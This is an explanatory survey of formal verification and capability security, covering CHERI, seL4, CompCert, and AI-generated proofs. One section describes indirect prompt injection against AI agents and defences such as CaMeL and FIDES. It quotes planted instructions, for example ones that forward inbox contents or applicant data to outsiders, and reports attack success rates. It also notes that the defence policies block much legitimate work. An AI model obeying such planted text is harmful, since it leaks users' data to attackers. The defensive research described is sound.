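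Nienhuis, Joannou and colleagues, in *Rigorous engineering for hardware security* (2020), describe a C program that stores a number at address 0x14 and a secret key right after it, at 0x18. The program takes a pointer to the number, moves it forward by one place and reads from there. An ordinary processor will often return the key. On CHERI, the pointer's bounds still cover only the four bytes from 0x14, so the processor stops the program.

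They also proved that CHERI follows the rules. From any state of the machine, one can work out which capabilities a piece of code could ever get. These are the ones in its registers, any that it can load from memory using those, and any weaker versions it can make. (CHERI can also seal a capability so that code can't use or change it without the right to unseal it, and the full definition covers this.) The theorem, called reachable capability monotonicity, states that

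reachable(later state) ⊆ reachable(earlier state).

By the first theorem, the set of permissions that code can reach never grows, whatever instructions the code runs. This holds until control passes to other code, such as another compartment of the program, and as long as the code can't reach the permission to use the processor's special system registers. By a second theorem, code inside an isolated compartment can't change memory outside it if the system set up the compartment correctly.

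The processor has about 180 instructions, any of which could break the property. Nienhuis and colleagues described each one in terms of nine basic actions, such as "store data" or "restrict a capability", and proved what each action can do. The proof assistant Isabelle checks the whole 33,000-line proof in 25 minutes. Stating and proving the properties took about three person-years, out of roughly 120 for the CHERI project.

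The work uncovered mistakes in a design that experts had already reviewed. For example, some older store instructions could write one byte beyond the permitted region. An instruction for calling another compartment gave the caller a capability that should have stayed sealed.

The proof covers the instruction specification for a single processor core, but not the chip that implements it, the operating system, or timing leaks. In *End-to-End Formal Verification of a RISC-V Processor Extended with Capability Pointers*, Gao and Melham report what they call the first extensive formal verification of a CHERI processor itself. They also cite a 2020 estimate from Microsoft's security team that CHERI would automatically mitigate 31% of reported vulnerabilities, or up to 67% with its more advanced features.

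### A proof that covers every attacker

Nienhuis and colleagues' theorem limits what hostile code can do before it hands over control. But a trusted program may call hostile code, or be called by it, thousands of times. *Cerise* (Georges, Guéneau and colleagues, 2021) proves that trusted code can keep its invariants across all these calls.

Suppose the trusted code keeps a counter that must always be positive. It gives an untrusted program an entry capability, which lets the program start the trusted routine that increases the counter but not read or write the routine's memory. The untrusted program may call the routine any number of times and run any other code in between.

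Georges and colleagues define which values are safe to share with unknown code:

- a plain number is always safe, because it grants no access
- a capability to read and write a region is safe if everything in the region is safe and stays so whatever the holder writes there, and if no invariant needs more than that
- an entry capability is safe if the routine behind it preserves the invariants.

A capability to write to the counter is not safe, because its holder could set the counter to −1. The central theorem is that code that starts with only safe values can't break any invariant, whatever its instructions.

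There are infinitely many possible attackers, but each runs instructions from the same fixed list, and the proof examines one step at a time. It assumes that the attacker holds only safe values and considers the next instruction. If the instruction adds two numbers, the result is a number, which is safe. If it loads a value through a safe capability, the value is safe by definition. If it tries to go outside a capability's bounds, the machine stops. If it calls the trusted routine, a separate proof about that routine applies. Each case therefore ends with the machine stopped or with the attacker again holding only safe values, so the argument covers runs of any length. The proof needs about as many cases as the machine has instructions. (The proof for LFI's verifier relied on the same idea.)

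The attacker's program is a list of numbers in memory, so the theorem also covers programs that rewrite themselves. Georges and colleagues count a crash as safe because it can't corrupt the counter, so an attacker can still stop the machine. They checked the proof in Coq for a small model with only some of CHERI's features, whereas Nienhuis and colleagues covered a complete instruction set. *Cerisier* (2026) extends the approach to attestation, which lets a program prove to others which code it is running.

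### AI agents as confused deputies

An AI agent is a language model that can call tools, for instance to read email or send money. It usually has broad access to its user's accounts, and it reads text written by strangers. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in that text, such as "forward the latest message to this address", and the model follows them with the user's permissions. The agent is then a confused deputy, and the injected text plays the same role as the billing file's name at Tymshare.

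Developers can train models to ignore such instructions, but training doesn't guarantee that they will. In 2025, Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced a different approach, CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning). As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, a planning model sees only the user's request and writes a short program for the task. A second, quarantined model processes untrusted text but can't call tools. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls.

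If the user asks for a summary of some meeting notes to go to Maria, the plan might be:

```
notes = read_file("meeting notes")
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise this", notes)
send_email("maria@example.com", summary)
```

Suppose someone has added to the notes an instruction to send the user's inbox to an outside address. The quarantined model reads the instruction but has no access to the inbox. The planning model could have added such a step, but it never sees the notes. The program has already fixed which tools run and who gets the email.

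A fixed plan isn't enough if the user asks the agent to send the summary to whoever chaired the meeting, because the plan must take the address from the notes, where the attacker can put a false one. CaMeL therefore tags every value with its sources and permitted readers, and the interpreter checks a policy before each tool call. If only company staff may read the notes, the interpreter refuses to send a summary of them to an outsider. CaMeL calls these tags capabilities, although they describe data rather than grant access as Hardy's capabilities do.

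### Labels that follow the data

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a related system built at Microsoft. FIDES labels data as trusted or untrusted and records who may read it. If one document is for Ann, Bob and Carla and another is for Bob, Carla and David, only Bob and Carla may read a text that draws on both.

FIDES's planner chooses one step at a time. If a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES puts the text in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool or ask a quarantined model about it. It can also open the variable, but everything it decides afterwards then counts as untrusted. Two policies use the labels:

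- the agent may take a consequential action, such as a payment, only if no untrusted data influenced the decision
- the agent may send information only to people who are allowed to read it.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks with planted attacks. With GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent and none against FIDES. Without its policies, FIDES let 21 through, about as many as the best filter in the comparison did.

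That zero depended on favourable conditions. Costa and colleagues labelled as untrusted exactly the data fields that the benchmark's attacks use, and a company wouldn't have such a list. AgentDojo's own scoring counted three successful attacks against FIDES, but the researchers inspected them and didn't count them as successes. One reason they give for rejecting such cases is that the policies allow the action, such as sending a Slack message without links. In *A2M* (2026), a defence modelled on FIDES reduced the harm from a newer attack, but 11% to 23% of attempts still succeeded, depending on the attacker's goal.

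The policies also blocked legitimate work. These are the shares of tasks that each agent completed when nobody attacked it.

| Tasks | Basic agent, no policies | Basic agent with policies | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| Slack | 93% | 20% | 48% |

Averaged over the four groups, the basic agent completed 84% of tasks without the policies and 42% when it had to obey them, while FIDES completed 50%. FIDES did worse on travel partly because GPT-4o handled the variables badly. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

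### When one agent instructs another

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks with comparable task performance. That result is for a single agent, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) found that the protection can fail when several agents work together, even if each uses CaMeL.

The researchers asked a group of three agents to send a colleague a summary of job applicants over Slack. One agent read the applicants' data from a database, where the researchers had planted an instruction to email the data to an outsider. A coordinating agent put the summary into a message to a third agent, which sent notifications. The first two agents had handled the planted text as data, but the third agent's planning model treated the whole message as its user's request, so it added an email to the outsider.

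Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by splitting each message between agents into a trusted instruction and a separate set of variables. Their interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. They then ran 949 attacks against each of five models, with these success rates.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | With split messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
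| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, but these were fixed attacks from a benchmark, so the result doesn't establish that newer models can do without it. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large test in which attackers adapted to their targets and some attacks succeeded against every leading model. With split messages, the protection depends on the interpreter's check, so the model doesn't have to recognise an attack.

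### Do useful agents need broad permissions?

One objection is that people want agents for open-ended work, and an agent that can't act on what it reads isn't much use. Costa and colleagues classified AgentDojo's tasks by whether the right sequence of actions depended on the content of untrusted data. It did in 5% of office tasks, 10% of travel tasks, 43% of Slack tasks and 44% of banking tasks. Many banking tasks, for instance, require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. FIDES blocks the resulting payment by design, because the policy can't distinguish a real bill from a forged one.

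For other tasks, the loss in performance seems to shrink as models improve. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance work, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL reduced task success by 21.6 percentage points on average over five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest. Splitting the messages reduced it by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest. The researchers also had to document the format of every tool's output in advance, since the planning model writes code for results it hasn't seen.

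A blocked agent can ask its user for approval, but users may approve too much. Costa and colleagues warn of confirmation fatigue but don't measure it. In a 2012 study of Android phone users, Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues found that only 17% paid attention to the permissions an app requested when installing it.

Capabilities can make some of these questions unnecessary. If a user picks a photograph in a file chooser, the system can give the app a handle for that photograph, because the user has already chosen what to share. Likewise, a request to email Maria specifies the recipient. But a request such as "deal with my inbox" specifies neither the actions nor the people, so the user has to grant broad permissions, answer many questions or accept that the agent will leave some of the work undone.

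### What permitted actions can still do wrong

An attacker who can't change an agent's plan can still change the data that passes through it. In Costa and colleagues' example, an attacker uses an email to instruct the quarantined model to write an empty summary, and the agent sends that summary to the right person. A forged invitation can also put a false meeting in the user's calendar. A policy could also require this data to be trusted, but the agent could then no longer summarise a stranger's email.

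Untrusted data can also determine which of the plan's steps run. If the plan is to pay an invoice when the quarantined model reports that the goods have arrived, a false delivery note can trigger the payment. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering, and their guarantee does not rule it out.

An action can reveal a secret even if its contents don't. Suppose an agent emails a clinic only if a test result is positive. Anyone who sees that it sent an email learns the result. FIDES restricts direct copying of confidential data but not this kind of inference. Costa and colleagues considered a stricter rule, noninterference, but rejected it because it would have stopped the agent from sending almost anything after reading confidential data.

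They also assume that the user's request, the tool descriptions and the models themselves are trustworthy. A planning model that someone has tampered with can do harm without an injected instruction, because its plans count as trusted from the start. It could delete every file that the agent is allowed to delete without violating either policy. If the agent holds a handle for only one folder, the model can destroy that folder but can't access the rest of the user's files.

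## What does a formal proof of a narrow property establish?

A handle for one folder confines a program only if the operating system's kernel enforces it, so a single kernel bug can let a program get around every permission. Linux has about 40 million lines of code where such a bug could be. A microkernel handles only a few tasks, such as switching between programs, passing messages and checking permissions, and leaves device drivers and file systems to ordinary programs.

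seL4 is a microkernel that controls access through capabilities. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, used Isabelle to prove that its C code does what a written specification requires. As far as they knew, nobody had done this before for a complete general-purpose kernel.

### Matching the C code to a specification

The proof establishes functional correctness, which means that the code never does anything the specification doesn't allow. The specification has two levels of detail, and the proof shows that each level matches the one above it. The levels differ, for example, in how they describe the scheduler, which chooses the thread (a running program or part of one) that gets the processor next.

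| Level | Size | How it describes the scheduler |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | 4,900 lines | pick any thread that is ready to run, or stay idle |
| Executable specification | 13,000 lines | search the queues from the highest priority down |
| C code | 8,700 lines | follow and update particular pointers in memory |

The levels also store information differently. For example, the record of which capability came from which other one is a tree in the abstract specification and a linked list further down. The proof therefore needs a relation R, which holds when a state σ of the specification and a state s of the code represent the same situation. For every operation, Klein and colleagues had to show the following:

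if R(σ, s) holds and the code can go from s to s′, then the specification allows a step from σ to some σ′ for which R(σ′, s′) holds.

R is true at the start and every operation preserves it, so the code stays within the specification however long it runs. The proof also shows that every call to the kernel finishes, and that no program can crash the kernel or overflow its buffers by passing it malformed arguments.

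Student projects and a port to another processor had already found 16 defects in the C code. The proof found another 144. Many were typing mistakes or misreadings of the specification, though some of these could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. In one case, the interrupt controller returned 0xFF to signal that no interrupt was waiting, but one piece of code tested for zero instead.

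The proof of the seL4 kernel took about 20 person-years, including nine spent on general tools. Designing and writing the kernel itself took 2.2 person-years. The proof is 200,000 lines long, according to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4.

### Designing a kernel for proof

Most of the work went into more than 150 invariants. A kernel's parts depend heavily on each other, so a change to one list of threads means proving that no other code can corrupt that list. Klein and colleagues restricted the design to keep this manageable:

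- most calls first check all arguments and permissions without changing anything, and then make their changes in a second phase that can't fail, so the kernel never has to undo a half-finished operation
- the kernel looks for interrupts only at a few chosen points, so other code can't run while an invariant is temporarily false
- device drivers run outside the kernel, and applications decide how to divide up memory
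- the verified kernel uses only one processor core
- the programmers gave up some features of C, including `goto`, calls through function pointers, and taking the address of a local variable.

These restrictions didn't make the kernel slow. Sending a message took 224 processor cycles, compared with 206 in a similar kernel that used hand-written assembly for this task. (In 2009 the proof didn't yet cover the fast version of the message code, but it did later.)

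Changing the kernel can require a lot of work on the proof, though. One new feature affected less than 5% of the code but broke many invariants, and repairing the proof took about a person-year.

### Integrity and confidentiality

A kernel can match its specification and still let one program overwrite another's files if the specification allows it. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) therefore describes further proofs about the specification itself.

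These proofs start from a policy, which is a diagram of who may do what to whom, like the one for the image converter and its two handles. The integrity theorem guarantees that any kernel call the converter makes changes only what the policy lets the converter change. A second theorem guarantees that the converter can't gain permissions beyond the policy, provided that the policy doesn't let separate groups of programs hand each other capabilities. Together, the two theorems cover a run of any length, whatever code runs in the converter's place.

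These proofs took only 7.4 person-months because Klein and colleagues could reason about the short abstract specification. Because of the earlier proof, the result also applies to the C code.

Confidentiality was harder to prove, because reading a secret leaves no trace in memory. The proof has to compare two runs, which makes confidentiality a hyperproperty. It starts with two states that look the same to the converter, and also to the running program if that program may send information to the converter. The states may differ in every other way, including in another customer's photographs. After one step from each, the resulting states must still look the same to the converter.

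This property doesn't automatically carry over from a specification to code. Suppose the specification lets the kernel set a public variable `v1` to either 0 or 1, and a programmer writes:

```
if (v2) v1 = 0; else v1 = 1;
```

The code always picks a permitted value, so it satisfies the specification. But if `v2` is another program's secret, anyone who reads `v1` learns it. Klein and colleagues had to remove from the specification every such free choice that programs could observe. They also changed the scheduler so that one group of programs couldn't influence when another group ran. All this took about 41 person-months.

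### What the proofs assume

| Assumption | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| The hand-written assembly code is correct | the kernel could restore the wrong values when it switches between programs |
| The 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct | the kernel could start in a state that violates the invariants |
| The kernel manages the processor's caches correctly | the processor could use out-of-date data or permissions |
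| The hardware works as described | a chip that is faulty or overheats could do anything |
| The system's permissions match the policy | the theorems would be about a different system |
| Devices can't write to memory directly | a device could bypass the kernel |
| Only the timer can interrupt (for confidentiality) | a program could learn about another's activity from its interrupts |

The confidentiality theorem does not cover timing or the contents of caches. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that one program could still pass secrets to another through known channels of this kind.

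In 2009 users also had to trust the compiler. A later tool checked the compiled kernel against the C code. It succeeded for every function in the original proof, except those the proof had assumed correct, at a modest level of optimisation that made most system calls 15% to 27% slower. At the level people normally used, it had succeeded for 214 of 266 functions by 2014. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* now lists compilation proofs for two families of processors, ARMv7 and 64-bit RISC-V.

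seL4's *What the Proof Implies* answers the question of whether the kernel has zero bugs with "Yes, of course, and no, of course not". The C code has no known way to depart from its specification, but someone who runs seL4 on an unverified processor, or with devices that write to memory directly, is relying on something nobody has proved.

### Attacking a helicopter

DARPA tested this kind of software in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. According to Fisher, in *DARPA’s HACMS Program*, researchers developed their tools on a small quadcopter, and Boeing's engineers then applied them to the Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself. A red team of professional penetration testers assessed both aircraft at the start. The team gained enough access to the original helicopter that it could have crashed the aircraft or flown it somewhere else.

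The engineers put the existing Linux systems into virtual machines on top of seL4 rather than rewriting all the software. They separated risky parts, such as the camera software, from the parts needed for flight, so a hijacked camera could send messages only along connections that the design allowed.

Quanta Magazine's *Hacker-Proof Code Confirmed* (2016) reports that the red team received full control of one of the Linux systems and had six weeks to break out, but failed. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2018) describes a helicopter flight in February 2017 with a safety pilot on board. Malicious camera software and a virus from a maintenance worker's USB stick attacked the mission computer during the flight. They took over some subsystems, but the helicopter flew its course and the pilot never touched the controls.

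The attackers' success against the original helicopter makes their later failure more informative, but six weeks without a breakout shows only that they didn't find one. The engineers also changed several things at once, including the architecture and the programming languages, so the exercise can't show how much of the improvement came from the proof about seL4. A well-designed but unproved kernel might also have survived six weeks. The remaining faults were in the Linux systems, which the red team already fully controlled, and the design prevented those faults from affecting the flight.

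### Fuzzing a compiler with a proof

A test of compilers allows a more direct comparison. CompCert is a C compiler that Xavier Leroy and colleagues proved correct in Coq. The theorem is that the compiled program behaves in a way that the C source allows. Estimates of the effort range from three person-years in *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) to six in *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*

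*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, published in 2011 by Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah, describes Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. Each program has only one correct result and prints a checksum of its variables at the end. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers and compared the checksums. If two differed, at least one compiler was wrong, so the researchers could find bugs without working out the right answer in advance.

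"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" reports more than 325 bugs found over three years, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two of the most widely used compilers. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid program and silently produced wrong code for another. This was initially true even of CompCert, a formally verified compiler, but its wrong-code bugs were in parts that the proof didn't cover. Some were in the front end, which reads the source code, and Xavier Leroy extended the proof to cover more of the front end.

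CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor caused another problem. One of the processor's instructions has only 16 bits for a certain offset, but the model didn't include this limit, so CompCert sometimes generated an offset that was too large. The theorem was true of the model but not of the real processor. The next tool in the chain caught the error by rejecting the instruction.

Yang and colleagues found no bugs in the middle of CompCert, where the proof covered the optimisations, although their tool found such bugs in every other compiler they tested. By early 2011, they had spent about six years of processor time testing the version then in development without finding a case where it generated wrong code. CompCert performs fewer optimisations than GCC or LLVM, which gives it fewer opportunities for mistakes, but the results are still good evidence that the proof eliminated the errors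 it was supposed to.

### A sorted list that is wrong

Klein and colleagues anticipated a cynic's objection that such a proof only shows that the code has the same bugs as the specification. They accepted this, but replied that a specification is shorter and easier to reason about. A short specification can still be wrong. Suppose someone asks for a program that sorts a list, and specifies only that the output must be in ascending order:

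for all positions i < j, output[i] ≤ output[j].

A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, because an empty list has no two positions to compare. Its author could prove the theorem in one line, and a perfect checker would accept the proof. The specification needs a second clause:

for every value v, the output contains v exactly as many times as the input does.

| Output for the input [3, 1, 3] | In order? | Same values, equally often? |
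|---|---|---|
| [ ] | yes | no |
| [0, 0, 0] | yes | no |
| [1, 3] | yes | no |
| [3, 1, 3] | no | yes |
| [1, 3, 3] | yes | yes |

The third row shows why the clause has to require each value to occur the same number of times in the output as in the input. If it required only that the same values occur, a program could drop duplicates. With both clauses, [1, 3, 3] is the only acceptable output. A proof about the output alone might still allow a program that never finishes, so the author should also require the program to finish.

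Professional programmers make similar mistakes. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* cites a 2024 paper that found ten specification bugs in real libraries, including an encryption library from Amazon.

### Three verified systems and sixteen bugs

In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues at the University of Washington looked for bugs in three distributed systems with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Such systems keep data consistent across several computers, even when some of them fail. The researchers reviewed the code, tested it and found 16 bugs.

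| Where the bug was | Number |
|---|---|
| Unverified code connecting the system to the network, files and libraries | 11 |
| The specification | 3 |
| The verification tools | 2 |

The 11 bugs in connecting code broke assumptions that the proofs relied on. Verdi's proof, for example, assumed that a server could recover its saved data after a crash, but a crash during a save could destroy that data. One specification bug was that IronFleet's specification didn't require the system to carry out each client's request exactly once, so a version that carried out a payment twice could have passed verification. The two tool bugs are part of the wider problem of faulty checkers.

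Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in the protocols, the rules by which the computers reach agreement, although protocol bugs are common even in mature systems without proofs. The proofs seem to have worked for the part they covered. The three systems were research prototypes, so their connecting code had probably been tested less than a commercial product's. Someone who knows a proof's assumptions knows where to test, and the researchers recommended testing those assumptions.

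### The Wi-Fi handshake

WPA2 is the security standard that most Wi-Fi networks used in 2017. When a phone joins a network, it and the access point exchange four messages to agree on a fresh encryption key. In 2005, Changhua He and colleagues at Stanford published a proof that this handshake keeps the key secret and confirms the identity of both sides. In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed that an attacker could still decrypt traffic.

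The phone installs the key after the third message and sends the fourth as a confirmation. It then encrypts each packet with the key and a packet number, which must never repeat under the same key. Vanhoef and Piessens's attack, known as KRACK, takes four steps:

1. The attacker blocks the fourth message.
2. The access point assumes that its third message got lost and sends it again.
3. The phone installs the same key again and resets its packet number.
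4. The phone encrypts new packets with numbers that it has already used.

WPA2 encrypts a packet by combining its bits with a keystream, a string of bits that depends on the key and the packet number. The operation is exclusive or (⊕), which gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match. Suppose the keystream is 1010, and the phone uses it for both 0110 and 0011. The attacker sees

0110 ⊕ 1010 = 1100 and 0011 ⊕ 1010 = 1001.

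Combining the two encrypted packets cancels the keystream:

1100 ⊕ 1001 = 0101 = 0110 ⊕ 0011.

If the attacker can guess that the first packet was 0110, perhaps because it was a standard network message, they can compute the second packet as 0101 ⊕ 0110 = 0011. The attacker never learns the key, so the 2005 theorem remains true, but its proof didn't cover when a phone installs a key. It lacked the requirement that a phone never use the same key and packet number for two different packets. Manufacturers enforced this requirement by no longer letting a repeated message reset the counter.

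### Is there a specification to prove?

How much software can benefit from such proofs depends on whether anyone can write the right specification. Galois, a formal verification company, has published arguments on both sides.

Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* is optimistic about formal proof. It came out a month after Mozilla, with the help of AI models, had found and repaired 423 security flaws in Firefox, which exceeded its total for the 15 months before that. Galois argues that defenders can't win by patching, since an attacker needs only one bug they missed. It wants engineers to prove the critical parts of software correct, such as those that isolate memory, control access and handle encryption.

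These parts tend to have short specifications. "This program can't change that program's memory" takes one sentence, and the seL4 proofs show that it can be made precise. Protocols for secure communication are another example. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* reports that formal analysis of a draft of TLS 1.3, which protects web traffic, found an attack that let an adversary impersonate a client.

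Mike Dodds of Galois takes the pessimistic side in *Specifications Don't Exist* (2025). He agrees that compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and microkernels have good specifications, and thinks verifying one of them is expensive but not difficult. But he considers these systems a tiny, unrepresentative niche. Nobody has a formal specification of a web browser or a word processor, and Dodds doubts that anyone could write a coherent one.

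His main example is PDF, which has a published standard and many working reader programs. A user whose document won't open tends to blame the reader program, so every program repairs faulty documents in a slightly different way. Most of the documents in a large collection are neither clearly valid nor clearly malicious. Galois spent several years on a formal specification for a DARPA project, but the specification matched neither what real reader programs do nor any agreed standard of what they should do.

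Customers often don't have a specification either. Dodds describes being given two slides in some cases and 7,000 pages of requirements in others. When he reports that a system violates its documents, the customer may answer that the difference doesn't matter or that the requirement changed six months ago. AI models are beginning to make proofs easier to produce, but that wouldn't settle what such a customer wants.

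Verification could also be harder to scale than Dodds suggests, even with a good specification. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* estimates from limited data, much of it from seL4, that the effort of a proof grows with the square of the amount of code. Linux is about 4,000 times as large as seL4. Starting from an optimistic eight person-years for seL4, Linux would need

8 × 4,000² = 128 million person-years.

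Nobody should take that figure literally, but it suggests why engineers prove small components first.

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Dodds himself gives Rust's borrow checker as an example of a simple, useful specification, because it rules out memory errors without anyone having to specify the rest of the program. Similarly, seL4 can confine a browser that nobody could specify, as it confined the helicopter's Linux systems.

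Confinement can't determine which customers of the upload service may see which photographs, because the service needs access to every photograph. Even "customers see only their own photographs" is the wrong specification if customers can share albums. The company would have to decide whether a shared link still works after its owner closes the account, whether support staff may open a photograph to investigate a complaint, and who owns a picture that two customers edited. A proof can begin only after the company has made these decisions, and it would have to be redone if they changed.

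## Can an untrusted AI write the code and the proof?

Experts needed years to find the proofs for seL4 and CompCert, but a company can use an AI model it doesn't trust to search for such proofs, then verify the result with a checker.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *P3*, describe the task in terms of three objects:

- a specification σ = (P, Q), where P is what the program may assume about its input and Q is what must hold for its output
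- a program π
- a certificate κ, from which a checker can establish that π finishes and satisfies Q on every input that satisfies P.

The model supplies the program π and the certificate κ. The specification σ has to come from the company or someone it trusts, because the checker confirms only that κ proves π satisfies σ. A model that also chooses σ can choose one that its program already satisfies.

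### Wrong proofs and missing proofs

If the model submits a wrong proof, the checker rejects it and the company has lost only the time this took. The model can then try again as often as it likes. That would be dangerous with a human reviewer. If a reviewer wrongly approves 1% of faulty programs, and the mistakes are independent, then the chance that at least one of 100 faulty programs gets through is

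1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

With a sound checker the chance is zero after any number of attempts. (If the checker has a bug, more attempts give the model more chances to hit it.)

*Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026) presents Aria, a system that gives the coding agent Claude Code a whole lemma (an intermediate theorem) to prove. If Coq rejects the proof, Aria sends back the failing step and whatever remains to prove, and the agent revises its proof. The agent gets up to thirty attempts.

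When the attempts run out, the company still doesn't know whether the program has a bug. The specification could be wrong, or the model could have missed an invariant, and some correct programs have no certificate that a given checker accepts.

Li and colleagues give an example of two correct programs that find the largest number in a list. The specification requires that the result is in the list and that no element is larger. The first program compares the first number with the largest of the rest. A proof can follow the same structure by assuming the claim holds for the rest of the list, then adding one number.

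The second program goes through the list and remembers the largest number so far. On [3, 7, 5] it starts with 3, replaces it with 7, and still has to look at [5]. The final result is 7, which isn't in [5], so the original claim is false for the remaining list. The proof needs a more general claim, that the result is either the remembered number or in the remaining list, and is at least as large as the remembered number and every number in that list. A model that doesn't find this claim will fail to prove the program correct, even though it is.

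The same thing happens on a larger scale. One task was to delete an entry from a kind of balanced search tree. An agent that settled on its code before working on the proof wrote 6,344 lines and failed, while an agent that planned the code and the proof together finished in 1,105 lines.

Attempting a proof sometimes exposes a bug. Category Labs, which develops software for the Monad blockchain, began modelling one of its designs in Rocq before anyone had implemented it. Within a few weeks, trying to prove that accounts could always cover their fees revealed a flaw in the design. The proof applied to a model of the design's checks, so Category Labs later had to prove that the C++ function matches the model.

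### From fuzz tests to proofs for 123 libraries

In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal verification company, tried this on libraries that people had written and tested for years. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for fuzzing open-source software (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*).

Each library in OSS-Fuzz comes with small test programs that feed generated bytes into one of its entry points, such as a function that decodes an image. Claude turned the tests into specifications by replacing "these inputs" with "every input":

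| | Claim |
|---|---|
| Fuzz test | the entry point didn't crash on any of the inputs tried |
| Specification | the entry point doesn't crash on any input that meets the stated conditions |

The Ukrainian news outlet РБК-Украина reports that Claude proved such statements for 239 entry points in the 123 libraries, and that Rocq checked the proofs. The proofs cover machine code for RISC-V, an open processor design, so nobody has to trust the compiler that produced it. A typical proof has about 600,000 lines, according to РБК-Украина's longer account. A person could not review a proof that long, but a sound checker makes human review unnecessary.

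Claude also found hundreds of bugs that testing had missed, repaired the code and proved the repaired versions. One bug, in an image decoder, appeared only with an input of about 64 megabytes and more than two gigabytes of memory. Fuzzers mostly try small inputs because those run faster, so they could have run for a long time without reaching it. Another bug let a counter drop below zero during decompression, which could cause an out-of-bounds write. A third was in libexpat, a widely used XML parser.

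The specifications came from fuzz tests, which is a strength of this design because people had chosen which functions to test before anyone thought of proving anything. But Claude translated the tests into specifications, and a mistake in the translation could have produced a weaker claim than the test suggests. The proofs also don't cover functions that no fuzz test calls.

Anthropic stresses that each guarantee holds only for the properties, inputs and assumptions in its proof. For example, a decoder that returns a black square for every photograph would satisfy a specification that only forbids crashes. So far the method handles single-threaded programs that have all their libraries built into one file and run in a model of Linux. Most servers use x86 or ARM processors, for which a compiler produces different machine code, so a company that runs a library on an x86 server can't rely on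 its RISC-V proof.

### Security software written by agents

In the Anthropic study, people had written most of the code. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes a project at the German security company secunet in which AI agents wrote nearly everything, including encryption routines, clients for secure network protocols and a messaging program. They used SPARK, a restricted subset of the programming language Ada. SPARK's tool GNATprove generates formulas called proof obligations for every possible run-time error and every contract that describes what a function must do, then passes them to automatic solvers. The human supervisor chose among the agents' proposals and reviewed the results but wrote no code, contracts or proofs for them.

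GNATprove proved 49,280 obligations for 77,700 lines of code. About a tenth of the obligations belong to a hash map that people wrote. The proofs show that the code computes the right mathematical function for AES encryption, the SHA hash functions and a key-exchange function. For all the network protocols, and for the encryption schemes meant to resist quantum computers, they show only that the code has no run-time errors such as overflows and out-of-bounds reads.

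A junior developer had needed about six weeks to write one of these schemes, FrodoKEM, and prove it free of run-time errors. The agents needed about six hours of supervision for the same work, a saving of human time of roughly 40 to 1. Philipp lowers this to 20 to 1 after counting review and the time spent on the agents' instructions, and he warns that the estimate rests on a single comparison.

The solvers failed to prove two true obligations, which the agent then proved in Isabelle. The proofs did not catch several other problems, which only weaker methods could address.

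| Problem | Why the proofs didn't cover it | What did |
|---|---|---|
| FrodoKEM's encoder packed two bits into each number, which is right only for the smallest variant | the specification didn't require the right number for the larger variants | published test values for the larger variants |
| SSH's key derivation had two inputs in the wrong order | no contract described this part of the protocol | a connection to OpenSSH, an independent program |
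| Code can leak secrets through its running time | contracts describe results, not timing | tools that test for timing differences |

SSH is a protocol for logging in to remote computers. Its standard computes each key as

HASH(K ‖ H ‖ X ‖ session),

where ‖ means that one piece of data follows another. The agent wrote K ‖ X ‖ H ‖ session. The first messages still worked, because they depend on H alone. Then OpenSSH and the agent's program encrypted with different keys, and the first encrypted packet came out as nonsense. If both ends had run the agent's code, they would have made the same mistake and understood each other perfectly.

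### A compiler proof and 217 lemmas about Rust

*Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (Paraskevopoulou, 2026) describes using Claude Code to prove the correctness of one step in CertiCoq, a compiler for Rocq's own language. The step gives every intermediate result a name, so that `f(g(x))` becomes `a = g(x)` followed by `f(a)`. The proof shows that a program gives corresponding results before and after this change.

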